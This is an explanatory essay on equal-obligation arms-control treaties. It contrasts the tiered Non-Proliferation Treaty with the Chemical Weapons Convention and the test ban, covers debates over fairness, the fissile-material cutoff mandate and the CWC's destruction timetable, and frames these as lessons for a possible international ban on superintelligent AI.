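# Arms-control treaties that bind every state alike: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and a possible AI prohibition

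## Treaties with two classes of member and treaties with one

An arms-control treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on making, owning, testing, trading or using weapons. A tiered treaty gives different classes of member different rights or duties. An equal-obligation treaty, which diplomats usually call nondiscriminatory, words its main prohibitions and duties identically for all members, so the United States and Luxembourg accept the same ones. The difference matters most when a few states already have the weapon, because an equal ban requires them to give up something the others don't have. Anyone who drafts an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, will face a similar difficulty, because companies in a very few countries are far ahead of everyone else.

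The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the standard example of a tiered treaty. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force (became legally binding) on 5 March 1970. It leaves five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) with nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to acquire them.

Two later treaties have a single class of member. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and has been in force since 1997, forbids every member to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges any member with a stockpile to destroy it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, forbids every member to carry out any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for some other purpose. It has never entered into force, because 44 particular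 states must ratify it first and several of them have not.

A columnist in The Japan Times praised the CWC for not creating a world of "chemical apartheid", in which a small group may own what everyone else must give up. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, distinguishes the CWC from the NPT by purpose. The CWC is a disarmament treaty that requires every member, without exception, to give up its chemical weapons permanently. The NPT is a non-proliferation treaty, meant first to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Zanders adds that a treaty requiring complete disarmament is final, so it needs no clause about later ambitions like the one in the NPT.

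### What each class gave and got

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides its members into two classes by date. Article IX of the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so, China most recently, in October 1964. Every other country counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India exploded a device in 1974 and five more in May 1998, but it could still join only as a non-nuclear member, which would mean giving up its arsenal. Changing the date would require an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of a majority of the members, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

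Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state get them, but does not limit what they build for themselves. Under Article II, the non-nuclear members undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires each non-nuclear member to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which then applies "safeguards", a system of inspection and monitoring, to all the nuclear material in that country's peaceful activities. The five have no such duty. They let inspectors in voluntarily, and Tannenwald notes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the inspections reach only a tiny fraction of their facilities.

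The non-nuclear members received three things in return. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all members to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article V, now outdated, offers non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research and development costs. Article VI, the most important of the three, commits each member to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. It formally binds Fiji as much as Russia, although only members with nuclear weapons have any to give up.

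Zanders gives a precedent for clauses of this kind. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, obliged its members to keep negotiating in good faith toward a chemical weapons ban. They agreed on one in 1993, but in the intervening eighteen years the United States and the Soviet Union stepped up their competition in chemical arms, and Iraq used gas in its war with Iran. A promise to negotiate can therefore lead to a treaty while restraining states very little in the meantime.

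The NPT also had an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. On 11 May 1995 that conference made the treaty permanent. The non-nuclear members thereby gave up their one scheduled chance to refuse to extend it.

### The charge of nuclear apartheid

Objections to having two classes of member predate the treaty's entry into force. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, but 21 states abstained, including India, France, Brazil and Argentina, according to the roll the IAEA printed that year. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the French view of the time that a treaty that stops some states from arming and leaves others free to go on manufacturing is not disarmament, only "a strengthening of the monopolies of the great powers". France, which had tested its first bomb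 in 1960, was itself due to be one of the five privileged states, and it later joined on those terms.

India's version became the best known. Singh (1998) defended the country's nuclear tests of that May in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, published in *Foreign Affairs* while he was senior adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee. He argued that the countries with nuclear weapons evidently believe deterrence works, since they insist on keeping them. Most other major nations, he argued, are protected by an ally's weapons, including NATO's members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, while Africa and southern Asia have neither weapons of their own nor an ally's protection. Singh called these separate grades of national security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", after South Africa's system of racial separation. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it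 not work in India?" He saw two fair outcomes, universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, and thought that the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 had made the existing arsenals permanently legitimate.

Singh made much the same complaint about the test ban, which suggests that identical wording does not settle the objection. He pointed out that the nuclear powers had carried out over 2,000 tests before they offered to stop, so he thought a ban that began in 1996 ratified their lead. But India was an original member of the chemical and biological conventions, and Singh cited this as proof that his government was consistent and would accept a prohibition if it applied to everybody.

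A critic in Himal Southasian thought principle had nothing to do with India's 1998 nuclear tests, and argued that India was militarily safer then than ten years before and faced a smaller nuclear threat. Singh's own essay relies heavily on China's arsenal and its help to Pakistan, security concerns that would have existed even under a perfectly fair treaty.

But Tannenwald stresses that India is far from the only complainant. She argues that states with no interest in acquiring nuclear weapons regularly use the language of fairness, which conservative critics of arms control treat as cover for states that want the bomb. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, wrote afterwards that there was little hope for non-proliferation under the rules of "nuclear apartheid". South Korea, a close American ally, resented Washington's refusal to let it enrich uranium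 and reprocess spent fuel when Japan could do both.

Tannenwald identifies four grievances among non-nuclear states. Some states are protected by their own nuclear weapons or an ally's, while the rest must rely on law and norms. The IAEA monitors non-proliferation, but no institution monitors disarmament. Inspections are compulsory for non-nuclear states and optional for nuclear ones. Finally, suppliers of nuclear technology have begun to interpret the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy as excluding the production of one's own fuel. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA described this last restriction as apartheid when the agency approved a shared bank of reactor fuel. As evidence that these grievances matter, Tannenwald notes that non-nuclear states that support the treaty have resisted stronger safeguards and tighter rules on withdrawal, though she grants that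 security worries and commercial interests also partly explain their resistance.

### The logic of inequality

Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist who had been in charge of non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, published "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" in *Foreign Policy* in 1985. He was still making the article's argument in 2025, the year he died.

Part of Nye's case is moral. In a column in the Taipei Times (2005), he argued that people who cared about impartiality and consequences could accept unequal possession under certain conditions. The owners would have to keep the weapons for self-defence only, take special steps to make their use less likely, use them to help preserve the independence of all states, and cut their arsenals as politics allowed. He thought the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. He rejected the claim that a sovereign state may run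 whatever risks it likes, because a new arsenal also puts the state's neighbours at risk, and they may refuse that risk.

The other part is self-interest, which probably explains more of the treaty's survival. In an interview for a television history, American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye said that many states join because they want their neighbours to stay non-nuclear and want inspectors there to check. The NPT imposes the same ban and the same inspections on two non-nuclear neighbours, so between them it is an equal treaty.

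Nye (2025), in *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?*, wrote that most states accept the inequality because the alternative, "anarchic equality", is more dangerous. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, gives the reasons. As more states own nuclear weapons, accidents become more likely, and so do crises that involve too many states for anyone to manage. A country close to its first weapon passes through a "valley of vulnerability" in which it may be less safe than before. Regions also differ in how many coups and civil wars they suffer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that up to twenty states would have the bomb within a decade, but sixty years later nine had it.

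The political theorist Kenneth Waltz disputed the premise in a 1981 paper, arguing that more nuclear-armed states may be better, since weapons that made the great powers prudent would do the same for regional rivals. Nye replied that this assumes leaders who never blunder. If Nye is right, each additional arsenal adds danger for everyone, whoever owns it, which answers Singh's question about India. But that is as much a reason against a British bomb as an Indian one. Here Nye defends the five recognised nuclear powers by arguing that the world cannot return to having no nuclear weapons, because some states would cheat on a promise to disarm.

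Ford (2011), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, drops Nye's conditions. Christopher Ford, a former US non-proliferation official, argues that if nuclear weapons threaten the survival of civilisation, it hardly matters whether the right countries own them, and an "unfair" outcome that averts catastrophe is a good one. He also points out that many of his opponents are inconsistent, because they call nuclear weapons useless, and a monopoly on something useless is not much of an injustice. Similarly, Henry Sokolski, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation*, argues that the disarmament promise was an unnecessary concession, because every state gains when fewer countries can start a nuclear war by accident.

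Ford may well be right about the ethics, but his argument does not refute Tannenwald's claim about behaviour, that a treaty relying on its members' willing help suffers when they feel cheated, justly or not. In the 1987 interview, Nye likewise expected support for the treaty to be hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing about their own arsenals. The historian William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the original justification for the five as a "temporary trust". Tannenwald also accepts a temporary inequality, as long as its end is in sight.

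By that standard the Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to be doing poorly. Its five-yearly review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row according to the United Nations press release *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Inequality between members accounts for only part of this record. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States and Iran fell out in 2026 over language faulting Iran, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. Inequality better explains the 2015 failure, which concerned a proposed conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, because Arab states have long resented Israel's exemption. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames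 the latest failure on the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which resisted serious talk of disarmament.

### How a state comes to be bound

Tannenwald writes that the NPT's arrangement appears to violate the principle of sovereign equality. In law, that principle, set out in Article 2 of the UN Charter, means that all states have the same standing and that none can impose a treaty on another without its consent. A state may still consent to a duty that others do not have, as every non-nuclear member of the NPT has done.

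States usually join a treaty in stages. By signing, a government endorses the text and signals that it means to join. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty's main duties, but the general law of treaties requires it to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, the state formally agrees to be bound, usually after approval at home (in the United States, by two thirds of the senators voting). Even a state that has ratified is not bound until the treaty enters into force, and every treaty needs an entry rule that sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify first. The NPT's rule required Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, plus forty others. A state that arrives later "accedes", joining in one step instead of signing and then ratifying, as France and China did in 1992. Under Article X of the NPT, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it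 decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The drafter of a treaty with one class of member must first decide what counts as treating states alike, since Singh objected to the test ban even though its text gave every state the same duty. The drafter must then decide what to do about existing weapons and whether to ban an object, as the CWC does, or an act, as the CTBT does. The next step is to write the entry-into-force rule and decide which states' ratification is essential. After that, the drafter must settle inspection and penalties, then limits on trade and the treatment of states that stay outside. One can then ask whether equal terms attract more members than tiered ones, and apply the same questions to a prohibition on ASI.

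## How to judge whether a treaty treats states alike

Singh objected to the test ban because of who gained from it, and a drafter also has to ask who gains from a treaty. Seven questions cover most of the complaints states have made about arms-control treaties. Anyone who has a treaty's text and knows something about its members can work through the questions.

The most obvious check is whether the treaty gives every state the same rights and duties, which means looking for any prohibition, definition or exception that names a state or sets a condition only some states can meet. The NPT fails this check because of how it defines a nuclear-weapon state. A treaty can pass it and still fail the other six, because the same rule affects a country with a thousand warheads very differently from a country with none. States may also have unequal roles in a treaty's councils, inspections and trade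 rules, even when the central ban is the same for everyone.

The next question is which states bear the burden. A duty to destroy a weapon places no burden on a state that never had it, while a duty to admit inspectors to chemical plants falls mostly on states with a chemical industry. Unequal burdens need not cause a grievance, though. In *The variety of institutionalised inequalities*, Thomas Müller (2019) examined the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, which ranked its members in one way for voting rights and in another for shares of the budget. He argues that scholars have overlooked how much more readily one kind of ranking is accepted than the other. A small state has good reason to object if a rich state gets a permanent seat, but little reason to object if the rich state pays more.

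It also matters which states keep an earlier advantage. A ban on future conduct leaves in place the results of past conduct, such as stockpiles, test data or experienced engineers. Singh made this point in his remark about the nuclear powers' 2,000 tests.

Two of the questions concern power over the treaty itself. The first is which states must ratify it before it takes effect. If the treaty names particular states, each of them can keep it from ever binding anyone, though naming them also protects the others from giving up a weapon while a rival stays out. The second is which states sit and vote in the treaty's governing bodies. Most treaties create a conference of all members, and some add a smaller council that decides matters between conferences. A state with a permanent seat or a veto on that council can weaken a rule that formally binds it.

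Equal treatment also depends on whom the treaty's bodies can inspect and punish. Equal inspection means checking states that nobody suspects. The IAEA spends money inspecting Canada and Germany, which Tannenwald explains by the symbolic value of treating like cases alike. Equal punishment is harder to arrange. The UN Security Council is responsible for enforcing non-proliferation but has no similar role in disarmament, and the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states are also the council's five permanent members, each with a veto.

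The last question is how members treat states outside the treaty. India and Israel never joined the NPT, and many non-nuclear members think that both get better treatment than Iran, which did join. Tannenwald warns that this teaches states that staying out has benefits. Members may also make the opposite mistake and impose burdens on a state that never agreed to the rules.

### Hierarchy, clubs and informal deals

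Taking unequal wording out of a treaty may shift the inequality elsewhere. In *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, Fehl (2013) traced the world's arms-control institutions from 1945 and sorted their inequalities into three forms.

Hierarchy is any recognised difference in rights among the members of one group, including a right of some members to command others. The NPT's two classes are an example. Exclusivity means that a limited group makes rules that affect states outside it. An early case was CoCom, a committee that Western governments founded in 1949 to keep arms and militarily useful technology from the Eastern bloc. The suppliers' clubs of the 1970s and 1980s, groups of exporters that agree on whom to deny sensitive goods, included members from both sides of the Cold War. Informality means that states cooperate without a binding treaty. Under the Proliferation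 Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, governments undertake to stop shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction, but no treaty obliges them to. *Institutionalized Inequality in Global Governance*, the description of Fehl's project at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), counts informality as a form of inequality because informal institutions often leave powerful states more room than weak ones to interpret the rules. An arrangement can be both exclusive and informal, but Fehl keeps informality as a separate category because it has effects of its own.

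Fehl found that arms control has undergone "institutional mutation", in which new forms of inequality keep replacing or supplementing old ones. She did not find the recent trend towards deeper inequality that many writers had described. She attributes the mutation to states trying to adapt to changes in power and in moral expectations while working with the institutions they inherited. For example, the NPT is very hard to amend, so when India's 1974 nuclear explosion alarmed the exporters of nuclear technology, they formed a suppliers' club alongside the treaty instead of changing its wording.

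Clubs have a weakness that hierarchies lack. Fehl observes that an exclusive institution needs more enforcement power to work, such as control over a technology, presumably because outsiders have accepted no obligation. A club of exporters therefore loses its power over outsiders once they can make the goods themselves.

Thomas Müller considers these three forms too narrow. In his view, research on unequal institutions pays too little attention to the competing ways of ranking states and to who chooses among them. The NPT's 1967 cut-off date illustrates his point, because a different date or criterion would have produced a different list of privileged states. Viola, in *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system*, is more pessimistic than Fehl and expects that ranking among states is more likely to increase as the international system includes more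 of them. If that also holds for treaties, a ban that aims at universal membership will come under particular pressure to create ranks.

Fehl's finding covers only one field of policy, and a club may still do less harm than the hierarchy it replaces. But the finding affects how to use the seven questions, because someone who applies them only to the treaty's text will miss the exporters who meet separately and the informal, unwritten understandings. The answers can also change over the years while the wording stays the same.

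### Fair procedure and fair outcome

No world government can make states obey rules, so it matters whether states think a rule deserves obedience. Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, gives three reasons why anyone follows a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule ought to be obeyed. The third is legitimacy, a particular state's belief about a particular rule, which does not establish that the rule is in fact just. The belief may come from what the rule requires or from how it was made.

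Hurd argues that an order based on fear needs enormous spending on surveillance and still gets poor compliance when nobody is looking. That makes fear an awkward basis for arms control, where much of the forbidden work can go on in secret. But fear, self-interest and belief that a treaty is right look alike from outside. A state that joined the NPT to get its neighbours inspected, as Nye thought many did, will behave the same way as a state that joined because it thought the treaty right, until their interests change. Hurd admits that nobody can be certain of an actor's motive, so a long membership list is weak evidence that a treaty's members think it fair.

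In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the legal scholar Thomas Franck divides fairness into two parts that vary independently. The first is fair procedure, meaning that those who make a rule and those who apply it follow the right process. Franck calls this legitimacy, a narrower use of the word than Hurd's. The second is fair outcome, or distributive justice in Franck's terms, which concerns who ends up with what.

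A rule's legitimacy and its justice can conflict. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran with their government's encouragement, and Iran defended the seizure by citing the embassy's earlier help to the Shah's secret police. Neither the Security Council nor the International Court of Justice was willing to consider whether that help justified or even mitigated the seizure. Diplomatic immunity was an old rule that nearly every government relied on, and Franck concludes that its legitimacy outweighed whatever justice there was in Iran's complaint. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines is the reverse case. It imposes the same ban on all its members, and some observers celebrated it as a defeat for the great powers, which had objected to it. But Fehl points out that its sponsors got this result by keeping likely spoilers out of the talks, which made the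 negotiation less egalitarian than earlier ones that included everyone.

Consent is the core of fair procedure between states, but Franck doubts that it is always enough. He lists four properties that make a rule seem legitimate:

- determinacy, meaning that the text is clear enough for states to know what it requires
- symbolic validation, the marks of authority that come from ritual, pedigree and age
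- coherence, meaning that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules
- adherence, its connection to the deeper rules about how states make law.

Coherence bears most directly on tiered treaties. Franck imagines a scheme that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M, which everyone would find absurd because nobody distributes benefits by alphabet. Coherence does allow unequal treatment that rests on a principle people use elsewhere. For example, the main world trade agreement of 1947 required members to give all their trading partners the same terms, but later allowed rich countries to give better terms to some fifty poorer ones, because strict equality would have harmed the poorer countries' trade. Tannenwald similarly argues that states can tolerate unequal rules that have a "principled basis", which for the NPT was its bargain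 over disarmament. She expects legitimacy to break down once the self-interest of the powerful replaces the principle.

A drafter can expect equal wording to reduce disputes over how a treaty's benefits are shared, but not to end them. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, writing for the Hiroshima Report (2013), finds a conflict over distributive justice in all the treaty systems on weapons of mass destruction, including those with a single class of member. Developing countries claim a right to receive help with the peaceful uses of the technology. States disagree about how much help there should be, how to weigh it against stopping the spread of weapons, and whether to give it according to need or on market terms. They also disagree about procedure, because the exporters' clubs that set the rules of trade leave developing countries out. Müller adds that the inequality between nuclear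 and non-nuclear members makes the conflict worse in the NPT.

### Does a ban on new bomb material treat everyone alike?

The dispute over fissile material is a hard case because its negotiators put the word "non-discriminatory" into their instructions and then could not agree on what it covered. Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that a nuclear weapon needs to explode, and making it is usually the hardest part of building one. The idea of a treaty to end its production for weapons dates to 1946. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023), President Eisenhower formally proposed one in 1956. The Soviet Union opposed it until Mikhail Gorbachev came out in favour in January 1989, but the first President Bush then turned it down.

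In December 1993, at President Clinton's suggestion, the UN General Assembly unanimously called for a treaty to stop states from making fissile material for bombs. The treaty was to be "non-discriminatory", negotiated among many states and open to effective international verification. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which its members would start talks. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) set out a mandate that repeated the General Assembly's words, and recorded the members' disagreements. Some thought the mandate covered only future production. Others thought it also allowed discussion of existing stocks, and a further group wanted to discuss how states manage the material they have. As a compromise, any delegation could raise any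 of these matters once the talks began.

According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt insisted on a mandate that explicitly included stocks. The five nuclear-weapon states and India replied that the 1993 resolution had won consensus only because it left stocks out, since earlier resolutions that included them had passed by huge majorities but never unanimously. Most countries wanted to deal with stocks but feared that insisting would wreck the talks, so they accepted the narrower mandate as a first step that would permanently cap military production by the five and bring some inspection to India, Israel and Pakistan.

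India's position in 1995 fits poorly with Singh's complaint about the test ban three years later, because a production ban that ignores existing stocks also preserves the lead of the states that hold them. A different Indian government was in office then, and its argument was about what the resolution covered. But India already had some bomb material in 1995, and it did not press the objection when a production ban would have protected its own stock.

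Identical wording is not enough to show that a treaty treats states alike. For example, one state might have 100 tonnes of fissile material, a second 1 tonne and a third none.

| Rule, worded identically for all | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop producing | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Stop producing and halve existing stocks | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Keep no more than 1 tonne | 1 | 1 | 0 |
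| Keep none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the stocks shrinks the gap between the first two states but keeps the ratio at a hundred to one. The ceiling makes the first two equal but leaves the third with nothing if the ban on production continues. Only the last rule puts all three in the same position, and the first state must do by far the most to comply with it.

Even the simple production ban can reasonably be called non-discriminatory. It would end the freedom of the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT to make as much bomb material as they like, and it would follow the common legal principle that new rules don't apply to past actions. But a state with a large stock gives up little by stopping production, while a state with a small one gives up its chance to catch up. The ban is therefore non-discriminatory in its effect on production but not in its effect on arsenals. Whether that is tolerable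 depends on whether the narrow treaty really is a first step, and the history of the disarmament promise in Article VI gives the non-nuclear states reason to doubt that it is.

Franck's notion of determinacy helps to explain how the mandate could win consensus and still produce no treaty. He describes a 1958 convention that extended a coastal state's continental shelf to a depth of 200 metres, or further if the waters allowed exploitation of the seabed. In effect this set no limit, and the negotiators used it to cover over their disagreement. The word "non-discriminatory" served the same purpose in the Shannon mandate. The conference never convened the committee in 1995. It agreed in August 1998 to set one up on the same mandate, according to the Government of Canada's *Fissile Materials Cut-Off Negotiations*, but this did not lead to a treaty. A later French draft, published by the International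 Panel on Fissile Materials, still uses the word in its preamble, although France was among the states that had wanted stocks left out.

Inspection raised a second problem of equality. The George W. Bush administration concluded that the treaty could not be meaningfully verified, and that a serious attempt could compromise the core security interests of key signatories. The Acronym Institute saw this as essentially a rejection of the Shannon mandate. The non-nuclear members of the NPT already accept inspection of all their nuclear material. A production ban without inspectors would have required only a promise from the five nuclear-weapon states, and so would have kept one of the differences it was supposed to remove.

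### The seven questions in brief

The table lists the questions with the parts of a treaty that answer them, and whether each mainly tests the outcome or the procedure.

| Question | Where to look | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do what? | Prohibitions, definitions, exceptions | Outcome |
| Who bears the cost? | Destruction and reporting duties, budget shares | Outcome |
| Who keeps an earlier advantage? | Start dates, rules on existing stocks and data | Outcome |
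| Whose ratification does the treaty require? | Entry rule | Procedure |
| Who sits and votes? | Council seats, voting and amendment rules | Procedure |
| Whom can its bodies inspect and punish? | Inspection rules, penalties, any role for the Security Council | Both |
| How do members treat outsiders? | Trade rules, suppliers' clubs beside the treaty | Both |

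## Disposing of weapons that already exist: the chemical destruction duty

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the strictest rule in the fissile-material example to poison gas, which is that every state must keep none. By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tonnes, a few other governments held much smaller stocks that they didn't admit to, and most states had none. The negotiators agreed fairly early that no state should end up with any. They found it much harder to agree on the ten years allowed for destruction, when some members would still be armed and others would not.

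### What Article I requires

In Article I of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993), members undertake "never under any circumstances" to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also promise not to make military preparations to use them and not to help anyone else do what the ban forbids. Members must destroy their own stocks, the factories that made them and any chemical weapons they abandoned on another member's territory. They may not use riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare.

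According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the words "never under any circumstances" in Article I rule out even retaliation against a state outside the treaty that has used gas first. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of gas in war but let states make and store it. Because of the reservations governments had attached, it barred the United States only from using gas first. A state could therefore lawfully keep a stock for retaliation. Article I removes that justification and requires states to destroy the weapons they hold.

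The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) avoids having two classes of member by requiring states to destroy the chemical weapons they already have. If it had only banned making or acquiring them, the United States and Russia would have kept their stocks while no other state could build any. Letting those who already have something keep it while denying it to others is called grandfathering, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does this for the five nuclear-weapon states. The NPT requires those five only to negotiate about disarmament. The CWC requires every possessor state, meaning any state that holds chemical weapons, to destroy them, regardless of when it acquired them. A member that has destroyed all its chemical weapons has the same standing as one that never had any.

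The duty covers weapons that a state owns or possesses, wherever they are, and any weapons in places under its jurisdiction or control, so a government can't escape it by moving shells to a base abroad. Article XXII forbids reservations to the convention's articles, so a government can't sign the convention and exempt itself from any of them.

Past conduct still produced some unequal burdens. Several armies had left gas shells in other countries. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that developing countries worried that they would find weapons left by former colonial powers and have neither the money nor the skill to destroy them. The final text gives both the host state and the state that abandoned the weapons a legal duty to destroy them, but the abandoning state must pay and supply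 the technical help. Another provision is open to every member but useful only to states that once had chemical weapons. It lets a member leave out of its declarations any weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985.

### France's security stocks and Bush's 2 per cent

From 1984 the members of the Conference on Disarmament worked on a shared draft, known as the rolling text. By 1989 it required every member to stop making chemical weapons as soon as the treaty entered into force and to destroy its stock over ten years. The delegations also accepted a principle of "undiminished security", meaning that no state should become less safe by joining. Bernauer shows that large and small possessors understood this principle differently.

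France objected to a plan in which all possessors destroyed their weapons at the same steady rate, because a country with a small stock would soon have nothing of military use while the superpowers still had thousands of tonnes. France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987) proposed letting every member keep or build a "security stock" of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes of agent until the last two years of the ten-year destruction period. Each member would make these weapons at a single factory open to inspectors, but could store them at up to five secret sites. The locations would be kept in a sealed envelope, which inspectors would open only if they needed to investigate a suspicion on site.

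France's proposal for "security stocks" gave every member the same right on paper, but it would have allowed states without chemical weapons to acquire them under a disarmament treaty. Almost every other delegation objected. The USSR's *Assessment of the proposal by France concerning "security stocks"* (1988) was one of several responses. The main arguments against the plan were that it would legalise a build-up, encourage the spread of chemical weapons and complicate inspection. Some observers also took the proposal as a sign that France had a small stock or wanted one, because the government had included a chemical capability in its defence plan for 1987 to 1992. President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal at the UN General Assembly in September 1988 and stated that France had no chemical weapons. He later added that France would not deny itself any type of weapon that other powers held,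 if it had the means to make it.

A year later the United States proposed an exception of its own. Bush (1989), in *Address to the 44th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, offered to destroy 98 per cent of the American stock in the first eight years of a treaty, provided the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the rest by the tenth year, but only "once all nations capable of building chemical weapons" had signed. Bernauer put the last 2 per cent at around 500 to 800 tonnes of agent.

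This would have been a tiered treaty, under which the United States, and presumably the Soviet Union, could lawfully hold chemical weapons while members without any were bound never to acquire them. It also had no end date. Bush counted more than twenty states that had chemical weapons or could make them, and any one of them could have kept the remaining American stockpile lawful by staying out of the treaty. Bernauer noted that it was unclear how to define a chemical-capable state. On most definitions the condition would still be unmet today, since North Korea and Egypt have never signed.

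The administration wanted to keep some weapons in reserve, arguing that other states would have less motive to join a treaty if the two superpowers disarmed completely before it was in force. It was also partway through a programme of binary weapons, which keep two chemicals apart until shortly before use. Press reports that autumn suggested it wanted to go on producing them under the treaty. France had just dropped a similar idea. The Soviet Union replied that both countries should stop production, destroy all their stocks or cut them radically before the treaty, and renounce use in all circumstances. It rejected the condition on the last 2 per cent.

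Some critics thought Bush's offer did too little, and others thought it gave up too much. Bernauer found little new in it, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its older stock by 1997. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chemical Charades* accused Bush of "confusing drama with substance". A critique in the Meselson Archive, the papers of the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, pointed out that the draft treaty required complete elimination within ten years. The Heritage Foundation's *Four Principles for Curtailing The Proliferation of Biological and Chemical Arms* wanted Bush to keep a small arsenal and take back his promise to destroy everything, arguing that an attacker must expect retaliation with American gas.

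Heritage was right that a member attacked with gas gives something up under Article I, because it can't answer in kind. How much it gives up depends on its other weapons and defences. Ramesh Thakur notes in his introduction to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) that gas has never decided the outcome of a war and that defences against it exist. The two large possessors also had nuclear weapons and very strong conventional forces, so they could threaten an attacker in other ways. A weaker state that had relied on gas as a cheap deterrent would lose more. Disarming equally in one kind of weapon leaves states unequal in others, which probably made the bargain easier for Washington and Moscow to accept.

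In 1990 Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that each country would stop making chemical weapons and begin destroying 80 per cent of its reserves, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. By then, better relations between the two countries had made the Geneva talks somewhat less urgent, but Iraq, which had already gassed Iranian troops, made them urgent again. The National Defense University's *US Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the prospect of Iraqi chemical attacks on the forces preparing to liberate Kuwait.

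Bush (1991), in *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, dropped the condition on 13 May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War. The statement committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its stocks within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. It also renounced the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, and offered other states technical help with destruction. To press states to join, Bush proposed that members refuse to trade in weapons-related materials with non-members. In effect, this replaced his 1989 plan to use the last 2 per cent of US stocks for the same purpose. Bush, in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, later called the finished convention "truly stabilizing and nondiscriminatory", which would hardly have described his earlier proposal.

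### Why the timetable uses percentages

The timetable is in an annex that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, publishes under the heading *A. Declarations*. It concentrates on Category 1 weapons, made from the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. A possessor must destroy at least 1 per cent of these within three years of the treaty's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. It must destroy weapons based on other chemicals, and unfilled shells and equipment, in equal yearly portions within five years.

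The years are counted from 29 April 1997, when the treaty entered into force, regardless of when a state joined. The Category 1 deadlines therefore fell in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2007. A state that joins after the ten years must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order set by the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states.

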